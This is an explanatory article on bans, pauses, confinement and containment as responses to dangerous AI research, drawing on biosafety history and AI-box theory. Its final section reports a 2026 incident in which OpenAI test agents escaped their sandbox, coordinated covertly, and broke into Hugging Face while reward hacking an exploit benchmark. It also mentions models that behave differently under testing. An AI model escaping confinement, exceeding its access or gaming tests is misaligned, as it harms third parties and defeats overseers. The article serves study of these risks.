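# Bans, Confinement and Containment as Responses to Dangerous AI Research

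## The kinds of response and how to judge them

Some researchers, and now some legislators, believe that part of artificial intelligence (AI) research could produce systems that do grave harm or that nobody can control. They have proposed banning or slowing this research, isolating AI systems while they run, and keeping finished systems inside the laboratory. A single company can carry out some of these measures on its own. Others need a law, and a few would need the United States and China to agree. Nearly all concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability so far, and superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. Laws and draft treaties define superintelligence in different ways.

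One fear is that somebody will misuse a capable model to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes underground markets that sell ready-made tools to attackers with little skill. Another fear is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classes this as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Loss of control would not require malice. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, relay the argument that extra computing power and protection against shutdown help with almost any goal, so systems with very different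 goals would all tend to seek them. A third fear is a race between states, each hurrying to develop advanced AI because it expects a rival to do so first. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that racing makes the other dangers worse because it leaves less time for caution, and they list war between great powers as a separate harm.

### From an idea to a running agent

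A frontier model begins with ideas for its design and training, the best of which companies guard as trade secrets. The developer then needs many thousands of specialised chips. During training, these chips repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model to improve its output. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute, and engineers count it in FLOP. The developer then refines the model for particular tasks, which is called post-training, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage. The result is a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight models.

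Users can ask a running model questions, or they can let it work as an agent, which carries out tasks by using software tools. Agents can also do AI research. They could build more capable models, which could then do the same, a process usually called recursive self-improvement.

Each response takes hold at a different point along this path.

| Response | Meaning | A plain example | Where it acts |
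|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | A legal prohibition on an activity or a kind of system, with no end date or with conditions for ending it | A law makes it a crime to train a superintelligence | Training, and in the widest versions the ideas |
| Pause | A halt to some or all development for a limited time or until a condition is met | All laboratories stop training stronger models for six months, as an open letter asked in 2023 | Training |
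| Pacing | Slowing the growth of capability without halting it | A rule lets each new model use at most twice the training compute of the last | Chips and training |
| Confinement | Keeping a running AI system from acting outside its assigned environment | A tester runs an agent on a computer with no network connection | The running agent |
| Containment | Keeping model weights, and the knowledge needed to reproduce a model, from leaving the developer | A company stores its weights so that no employee can copy them alone | Weights and ideas |

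Confinement and containment can fail separately, though many sources use the terms interchangeably. If a thief steals the weights of an idle, perfectly confined model, only containment has failed. An agent can also breach confinement by e-mailing strangers while the company keeps its weights secure. An agent that copies its own weights to an outside computer defeats both.

The distinction between a ban and a pause is not sharp. Barnett and Scher want a worldwide moratorium, which they call a Halt, that would last for as long as safety requires. By the definitions above it is a pause, because it ends when a condition is met, but they think it might last for decades, and for a company subject to it, that would be almost the same as a ban.

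Much of the practical interest is in chips. Barnett and Scher give four reasons: advanced training needs many of them, large numbers of them are detectable, anyone can count them, and the supply chain is concentrated. Ideas have none of these properties, so a ban on research is much harder to police than a limit on training. But measures that act early, such as a limit on training, do nothing about models that already exist, including those whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. Early and later measures are therefore partly complementary, and companies already combine them. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers who layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

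### Relinquishment and its critics

The modern argument over stopping such research goes back to an essay in Wired (2000) by Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems. Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because all three might produce things that copy themselves. Twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had come mostly from government laboratories, but the new technologies were commercial, and he feared that knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction with them. He rejected settling other planets as a solution because the problem might follow people there, and he rejected a technical shield because it would be about as dangerous as what it was meant to stop. The only alternative he saw was "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, an approach he called relinquishment.

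Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. By his account, the reasoning was that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so a country that developed them would create a threat to itself. Model weights are also very expensive to make and cheap to copy. Verification (checking that another party is keeping an agreement) gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and Joy expected companies and citizens to resist inspections. He called the problem difficult but not unsolvable.

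The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that autumn in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He said the developments were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. "Inevitable" can mean that people will never agree to stop, or that stopping would not succeed even if they did agree, and these two claims need different evidence.

Some years later, Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed the full range of proposed responses to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. They sorted the responses into action by society, external constraints on a system, and safe internal design. They did not consider relinquishment viable. They could find no case in which humanity had permanently given up a general, multi-use technology, and no theoretical reason to expect one.

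Some supposed precedents for giving up AGI research did not last. Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s and China gave up seafaring in the 1400s, but Japan fought in the Second World War and China now has a navy. Western countries abandoned the pesticide DDT and the refrigerants known as CFCs, but those had reasonable substitutes and AGI probably has none. James Hughes objected that a prohibition would only move the technology to other countries. He also thought biological weapons were a poor model, because no country had to give up vaccines and other peaceful biology, whereas he saw no clear line between safe and dangerous AGI research.

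Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey says that relinquishment shares the problems of regulation "but to a greater extent". These problems recur in later debates. One uncooperative country might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The first country to build AGI might gain an immense military and economic advantage, so restraint by some could encourage others to hurry. Several authors covered in the survey thought AGI would be much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons. Developers who regard the rules as a nuisance may follow only the letter of them. Sotala and Yampolskiy still generally supported regulation, because many technologies have come under international rules and an arms race would be among the worst outcomes. They also thought confinement worth developing as a first line of defence, though not against a system far more intelligent than the people confining it.

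The argument from secrecy looks weaker now than when the survey was written. Training a frontier model takes chips in quantities that are hard to hide, and the survey itself acknowledged that cutting-edge work tends to need large, detectable investments. The argument from multiple uses looks stronger, if anything, because the chips and methods behind a dangerous model are also behind many useful ones. The historical argument proves a little less than it seems to, because it tests whether a ban can be permanent. If Japan did without firearms for a long period and then took them up again, that counts against a permanent ban, but somebody who wants thirty years to solve a safety problem could reasonably find it encouraging.

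### Four futures

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Sotala had worked, published an edition of the survey as one of its technical reports. The institute has since turned towards policy. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher, writing for its technical governance team and not for the institute as a whole, compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and favoured a halt.

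In the preferred future, states first build what the paper calls an Off Switch, which is the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. They use it when they judge the time has come. The second future is a US national project, in which the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to gain control over AI development everywhere else. The third is light-touch regulation, which is roughly the world at the time of writing, with companies in the lead and governments intervening little. In the fourth, great powers hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had put this idea forward earlier in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

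Barnett and Scher rated each future on four dangers. "Lock-in" here means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

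The authors based these ratings on their own judgement, not on a model or a survey of experts. The ratings also depend on assumptions stated in the paper's appendix, chiefly that aligning AI, or making sure a system has the goals its makers intended, is hard and may take decades. If so, nobody would win a race to superintelligence, because neither the United States nor China could control the system it built, and one would be as deadly as the other. A reader who expects alignment to be fairly easy would give the national project a lower loss-of-control rating, which would remove much of the case against it.

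A further problem is that the top row describes a halt that is already in place and working. The paper lists "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks, but the four ratings do not reflect this, and a halt that half the world ignored would not score "low" on any of them. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not currently exist, which is why their main request is to keep the option open by building the Off Switch in advance. Researchers at MIRI have since drafted an international agreement along these lines.

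The sabotage future shows how two measures can conflict. It requires security good enough to keep model weights from terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments monitor and interfere with one another's progress. Containment that kept out foreign intelligence services would remove the threat of sabotage that the arrangement depends on.

### Questions to put to a measure

Comparing measures as different as a disconnected computer and a treaty requires asking the same questions about each. The first is who must act. One laboratory can disconnect a computer, but a halt eventually needs every country that could train a dangerous model to take part. Barnett and Scher think the United States might begin a halt alone if its lead were large enough, and use the time to negotiate. If it had a small lead or none, they think China would have to stop at the same time.

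The next question is whether the measure is technically possible, which requires that someone can state what is forbidden and check for it. Counting chips is comparatively easy, but measurements of how dangerous a model is can be misleading because, as AAP notes, some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Whether a measure could be adopted depends on what governments, companies and voters want, which can change quickly. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a suggestion that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the prospect of AGI obvious to everyone. But full AGI might follow before diplomats could finish a treaty.

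A measure should also be judged by which harm it would prevent, how long it would remain effective, and what drawbacks it would have. Confinement does not prevent theft, for example, and containment does not stop a government from misusing its own model. Barnett and Scher expect control over chips to become less effective as better methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, and as more countries learn to make chips themselves. A halt delays any good the technology would have done, and an authority that could shut down AI projects worldwide might abuse that power, a risk that Barnett and Scher concede and hope to reduce through shared control. Confinement also makes a system less useful to its owner, who will be tempted to loosen the restrictions.

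Of these questions, people most often confuse whether a measure will be adopted with whether it would work. "That will never happen" is a claim about politics, while "that would not help" is a claim about engineering, verification and how people behave under the rule. The chance that a measure prevents a harm is the chance that it is adopted multiplied by the chance that it works once adopted. Suppose a treaty has a 5% chance of adoption and a 90% chance of working if adopted, while a company rule has a 90% chance of adoption and a 5% chance of working. Each has a 4.5% chance of preventing the harm, but persuasion, or an event that changes minds, could raise the treaty's chance a great deal and the company rule's to no more than 5%. This calculation is too simple in one respect, because the two chances affect each other. States are reluctant to sign agreements they cannot verify, and an agreement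 that only some states sign may fail for that reason alone.

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan grew out of a proposal for states to hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency. It never came into force, and Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes for the view that Stalin's government would almost certainly have refused it whatever the terms. This is good evidence about whether states would adopt such an agreement, but not about whether the agency, once running, would have kept the bomb out of national hands.

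## The precedent of biology: moratoria, a treaty and secure laboratories

Biology offers better evidence than the Baruch Plan because biologists and governments did adopt restrictions and then had to deal with the consequences. A treaty outlawed biological weapons in 1972. In 1974, molecular biologists postponed some of their own experiments, and in 2014 the American government stopped funding work that might make certain viruses more dangerous. Laboratories have also spent decades trying to prevent dangerous microbes from escaping.

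### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. To copy it, they put it into the bacterium *E. coli*. This caused concern because strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to investigate, and a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University responded with a one-page letter in the journal *Science*.

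Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first was building new plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on) that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked only that researchers think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They admitted that they were judging a potential risk with little data and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines. Finally,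 they called for an international meeting early the next year.

The request was narrow and came with a plan for ending the moratorium. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium "was universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, so this means only that no violation came to light.

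In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries, with some lawyers, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk, starting strict and changing as knowledge improved. It described four levels of containment. At the lowest, people wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at work. The next level added a ban on pipetting by mouth. The highest had air locks, showers and treatment of everything that left the room, including the air.

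The participants put even more trust in biological barriers. Geneticists could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which the participants expected to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". Researchers had to test these weakened strains before relying on them. Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

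NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It began loosening them in 1978 as evidence accumulated. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In one test, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice, but the mice did not become infected. By the early 1980s, most recombinant experiments needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt from the guidelines.

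The episode is good evidence that scientists will stop, but much weaker evidence that stopping prevents disasters, because the feared hazard turned out to be small. The more useful lesson may be how the biologists proceeded. They named particular experiments, found ways to test the danger, and changed the rules when the results arrived.

### The gain-of-function pause

The next dispute concerned a more obvious danger. H5N1 bird flu had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. In 2011 two research groups reported that they had mutated the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. This is gain-of-function research, a loose term for work that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research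 Using Pathogens* that the main authors and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, then extended the pause, which lasted about a year.

A government pause followed several embarrassing accidents. In 2014 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose laboratories should have been among the best run in the country, reported that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria instead of killed ones and contaminated a mild flu strain with deadly H5N1. Vials of smallpox virus also turned up, 35 years after they should have been gone. One group of scientists called for curbs on creating potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been measured and safer methods compared. Another group, which included the leaders of both ferret studies, answered that such research was safe and essential, and that its benefits were hard to predict.

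On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the respiratory diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Agency heads could exempt research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The pause affected 21 projects, and ten of them, on flu or MERS, received exemptions. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that Francis Collins, then director of NIH, thought the other eleven were "probably obsolete" by the time it ended.

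The moratorium ended in December 2017, when the health department began requiring officials above the funding agency to review each proposal for work expected to produce an enhanced pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. They considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method existed, and whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls this last test the "No Blue Sky" principle and thinks it is the most important. Studying a pathogen that nature is very unlikely to produce offers little protection, and the main way such a pathogen could cause an outbreak is by escaping from the laboratory that made it.

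In seven years only four proposals went through the review. Officials approved two with changes, funded the less risky part of another, and refused the last. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institution did research that might create such pathogens. Several respondents may have worked at the same place, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Unless that explains the difference, most of the relevant research was not being reviewed, as Epstein points out.

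The definition also caused the best-known dispute over the policy. NIH had funded experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which researchers combined parts of bat coronaviruses. NIH decided neither the pause nor the later review applied, but told the researchers to stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul called this gain-of-function research, and the NIH official Anthony Fauci denied that it was. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required the special review. The origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled, but NIH has said the viruses in this project were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have produced it.

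### From review to prohibition

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for what his executive order calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set out the full rules in July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such work.

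The ban is defined by outcomes instead of a list of microbes. Agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. The seven include making an agent more transmissible, helping it defeat immunity or treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. If research only might lead to one of the seven outcomes, an independent body must review it first. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

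The policy governs federal money, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would take further legislation. Institutions with federal grants must report relevant work that other funders support, but companies that take no federal money are only strongly encouraged to follow similar rules. The policy generally allows purely computational research, such as designing a new pathogen on a computer, but it covers anyone who plans to make the resulting organism with federal money.

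Even people who want tighter control disagree about whether these definitions will work. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the review of borderline cases because no list could anticipate everything that biologists might do. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The article also says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy takes effect in mid-November 2026, so nobody yet knows how reviewers will apply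 the definitions.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It had to restrain governments that wanted to keep secrets from each other, whereas a funding agency can at least read its own grants. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. This wording protects vaccine research, but it makes legality depend on purpose, which is hard to see from outside because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

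The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. These weak terms made the treaty easier to join, as did the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons, which Joy later took as his model.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 somebody at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over a nearby factory and town. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the real toll is uncertain, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed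 most of the hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident in 1992.

Western governments suspected the truth within a year but had no way to inspect the building. The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the cheating by making it hard to disprove claims that other countries were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that his superiors had assured him the Americans were secretly making such weapons as well. The treaty still has no inspectorate. Its members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

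The Biological Weapons Convention helped to make biological weapons disreputable, and no government now openly defends having them. But it failed to stop the largest biological weapons programme of its time. Anyone who wants an AI treaty between rivals therefore has more to learn from nuclear arms agreements, some of which provided for inspections.

### Secure laboratories and what escapes from them

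Modern biosafety levels (BSL) retain Asilomar's four-level scheme. Biologists use "containment" for everything that keeps an organism inside the laboratory, so the word covers both the measures AI developers would call confinement and those they would call containment.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Strains that do not make healthy adults ill | Laboratory coats, hand washing, an ordinary bench |
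| BSL-2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes droplets |
| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria, SARS virus | Double doors, air that flows inwards, all open work in cabinets |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus and others that often lack a vaccine or cure | Pressurised suits or sealed cabinets, filtered exhaust, treated waste, showers on leaving |

These precautions reduce escapes but do not eliminate them. Researchers have counted 70 reported accidental leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. The count omits accidents that nobody noticed or reported, and it cannot be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many experiments went safely.

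The natural SARS epidemic had ended by July 2003, which made later cases easy to trace. In late August a graduate student in Singapore fell ill after working on a different virus, West Nile. Investigators found that SARS virus had contaminated his samples and that the laboratory's procedures were poor. In December a researcher in Taiwan caught SARS after cleaning up spilled waste at a BSL-4 laboratory without proper protection. Neither man infected anyone else. In spring 2004 an outbreak in Beijing infected nine people and killed one, the mother of an infected researcher. Laboratory staff there had taken virus they believed they had killed out of a high-security laboratory to work on it in an ordinary one. The inquiry concluded that their method of killing the virus was inadequate.

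In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle and other livestock, appeared on a farm in Surrey, England, and eventually reached eight premises. A few miles away, at Pirbright, a government-funded institute and a vaccine company shared a site where they worked with the virus. The strain matched one in use there, and investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old, badly maintained drains into soil that construction vehicles then carried off the site. A later review also criticised having the site licensed by a ministry that was one of its major customers.

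In each of these escapes, an organism got out because people thought it was harmless or had neglected part of the building, not because it overcame a barrier that was working as designed. Most leaks have stayed small, but not all. The H1N1 flu that spread around the world in 1977 closely matched strains from about 1950, and most researchers now think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

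Reporting rules also have gaps. Institutions must tell NIH immediately about possible exposures at BSL-3 and BSL-4, but the current guidelines cover only research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. A draft policy would also cover natural microbes that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). NIH is accepting comments on the draft until 19 October 2026.

### How far the precedent carries over

The 1974 moratorium is the most encouraging of these cases for anyone who wants AI researchers to restrain themselves, but its circumstances were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, and the signatories of the Berg letter included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the technique. Only a few companies can train frontier AI models, but they compete with one another, and thousands of people elsewhere improve the methods or adapt open-weight models.

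American biologists also depended heavily on NIH, which could restrict most of them through grant conditions, without a new law. Private investment pays for most frontier AI, so officials cannot stop it by withholding grants. The commercial stakes in recombinant DNA were also low. In 1975 Berg and colleagues wrote that it had found no practical use, and Genentech, the first well-known company to exploit it, started the following year. AI companies, by contrast, already sell their models to millions of people.

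The full moratorium lasted about seven months, and the three-year funding pause exempted nearly half of the projects it had affected. No voluntary halt in biology has lasted for decades, which is how long Barnett and Scher think an AI halt might need to last. The early biologists could also test their main fear directly, by feeding bacteria to mice. Testing is harder for AI developers because some models behave differently when they are being tested.

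People who think the precedent applies to AI have replies to several of these points. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause cited human cloning and gain-of-function research as technologies that society had already halted. Early biotechnology companies generally followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily despite their commercial interests, partly because they feared stricter laws. AI also depends on a bottleneck in the supply of chips, which could make it easier to restrict than recombinant DNA experiments, which can be done on a laboratory bench.

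The reply about chips is the strongest, because control over chips could restrain AI research as control over grants restrained biology. But the biologists of 1974 needed only one another's consent. Governments would have to enforce a limit on chips, and some of them are rivals, as the members of the Biological Weapons Convention were.

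## Confining a running system: the theory and the incidents of 2026

Confinement is AI's closest equivalent to a biologist's sealed room. It usually means running a model in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits which programs the model can run and what they can reach. Frontier developers already test their models in sandboxes, but in 2026 models from two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into other organisations' computers.

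### From Lampson's problem to the AI box

Computer scientists studied confinement long before AI systems needed it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to keep a program from passing information to anyone except its caller. For example, a customer might want to run a company's program on private data without letting the program send that data to the company. Blocking the obvious routes is not enough, because a program can also signal through side effects not meant to carry messages, such as how heavily it loads the machine. Lampson called these covert channels. He also set a condition that turned out to matter in 2026, which is that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the operator must confine the second program too.

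Writers on AI later imagined a stricter version, the AI box, in which a very intelligent system runs on a sealed computer and people can talk to it only through a narrow link. The idea is attractive because the people outside need not know the system's goals. Its weak point is the person at the other end of the link. In 2002 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI in typed conversations with volunteers who had resolved not to release it, and he reported that they released it anyway. He kept the conversations secret and the AI was played by a human, so the games provide little more than anecdotal evidence about persuasion.

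Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the survey of responses to AGI, restated Lampson's problem for AI in 2012. He proposed limiting what could pass through the link, for example to short answers from a fixed list, and asking the AI only questions that people could eventually answer without its help. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) addressed the more practical problem of sandboxing software for intelligent programs at any level of ability. A year earlier, the same three authors had warned that testing a highly capable AI might be unsafe because the system could have reasons to tamper with the test. Their warning was speculative at the time. Most of the forecasts they cited in 2017 put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

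### What a box costs

A computer with no cables, no screen and nobody listening would confine almost any AI system, but the system would be useless to its owner. A useful system has to affect the world, and any channel that allows useful effects can also allow harmful ones.

The narrowest route is an answer that a person reads. The answer may be wrong or manipulative, and the person may act on it. If the answer is code, somebody will run it, perhaps without understanding all of it. An agent also needs files, tools, and often a source of software to install, and it can do damage before anyone has read what it did. Even a test score is a channel, because developers use scores to decide whether to release a model. A system that could falsify its own score could therefore affect the world without any network connection.

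Narrowing the channel gives only limited protection, because answers add up. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little for a computer virus or a persuasive speech. But 20 such answers can pick out one of 2²⁰ possibilities, a little over a million, and a researcher who finds the system useful will ask more than 20 questions. Yampolskiy's restriction to questions people could answer themselves also makes the system less useful, because those are the questions for which they least need a superintelligence, although they might still value the speed.

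In practice, developers settle somewhere in the middle. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its sandboxes blocked the internet for some tasks but let models install software from an internal service, which could go online to fetch it. This was reasonable, since many programming tasks are impossible without standard software. But the service was also a program outside the sandbox that the confined agents could call, which is the situation Lampson's condition addresses.

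### Does a theorem rule confinement out?

Some researchers have argued that confining a superintelligence is impossible in principle. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues reason that a superintelligence could run any program, so a guard that had to block only harmful behaviour would need to tell whether any given program would do harm. They then use the halting problem, a famous result in computer science, to show that no general test can do this.

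The proof depends on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this correctly for every program. If a perfect halting tester existed, a programmer could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the tester to check what that program does when given its own text. The contrary program then runs forever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own text, the tester's result about it must be wrong, so a perfect tester cannot exist.

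The argument about harm goes from there:

1. Suppose there is a test, Harm(P, x), that always tells correctly whether running program P on input x would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input y. Write a new program, B, that first runs T on y in a harmless simulation and then, if that ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. If T stops on y, B goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, B never reaches the harmful step. So B does harm exactly when T stops.
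4. Applying the Harm test to B would therefore reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T and y, and so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The Harm test cannot exist.

The proof is valid if the simulation in step 2 is harmless, but it proves less than the paper's title claims. It doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to the programs on an ordinary laptop, which people confine fairly well without a perfect test for harm.

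The theorem also concerns only tests that work for every program, so tests for restricted classes of program remain possible. For example, a program with no loops or other repetition always stops, and you can check whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Real AI systems have limited memory, and their owners can limit how long they run. Predicting harm would still be very hard under those limits, but mostly because of the complexity of the model and the world rather than the halting problem.

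A cautious guard can let through only the programs it can show to be safe and refuse all the others, including any it has not settled within an hour. The theorem allows such a guard, which never approves a harmful program. But the theorem also implies that the guard must refuse some harmless programs, because a guard that always reached a decision and refused only the harmful ones would be the impossible test. At present, a guard that required proof would refuse nearly everything, since nobody can prove much about how a large AI model will behave, so the trade-off between safety and usefulness remains.

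Undecidability played no part in the failures of 2026, and it does not limit every kind of confinement. A guard that judges programs is only one kind. A computer with no network connection cannot send data over the internet whichever program it runs, so nobody has to predict what the program would do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to find out the most the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

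The agents bypassed both restrictions. Starting on 8 July, they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the supporting software service, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release did most of this, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The best account of the scale is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack and divided up the work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments to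 others.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the attackers tampered with its public models and datasets. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to add that the agents had used four accounts on other services. They later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The harm was serious for Hugging Face's engineers, who had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but much smaller than 700 capable agents might have caused if they had wanted to do damage.

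Restrictions on AI also hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. The attackers had been running without the safeguards of leading commercial models, but when Hugging Face's staff tried to use those models to analyse the attack, the safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used an open-weight model instead.

### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI describes this as reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score in a way its makers did not intend. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some were impossible by mistake, because the intended flaw could not be exploited. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier things as they spent more effort.

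Accounts differ about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. The company believed they were looking for the answers, and its timeline, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), calls the whole intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". Wijk and colleagues agree that it was cheating but think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to generate correct answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers, and the attack gained them nothing.

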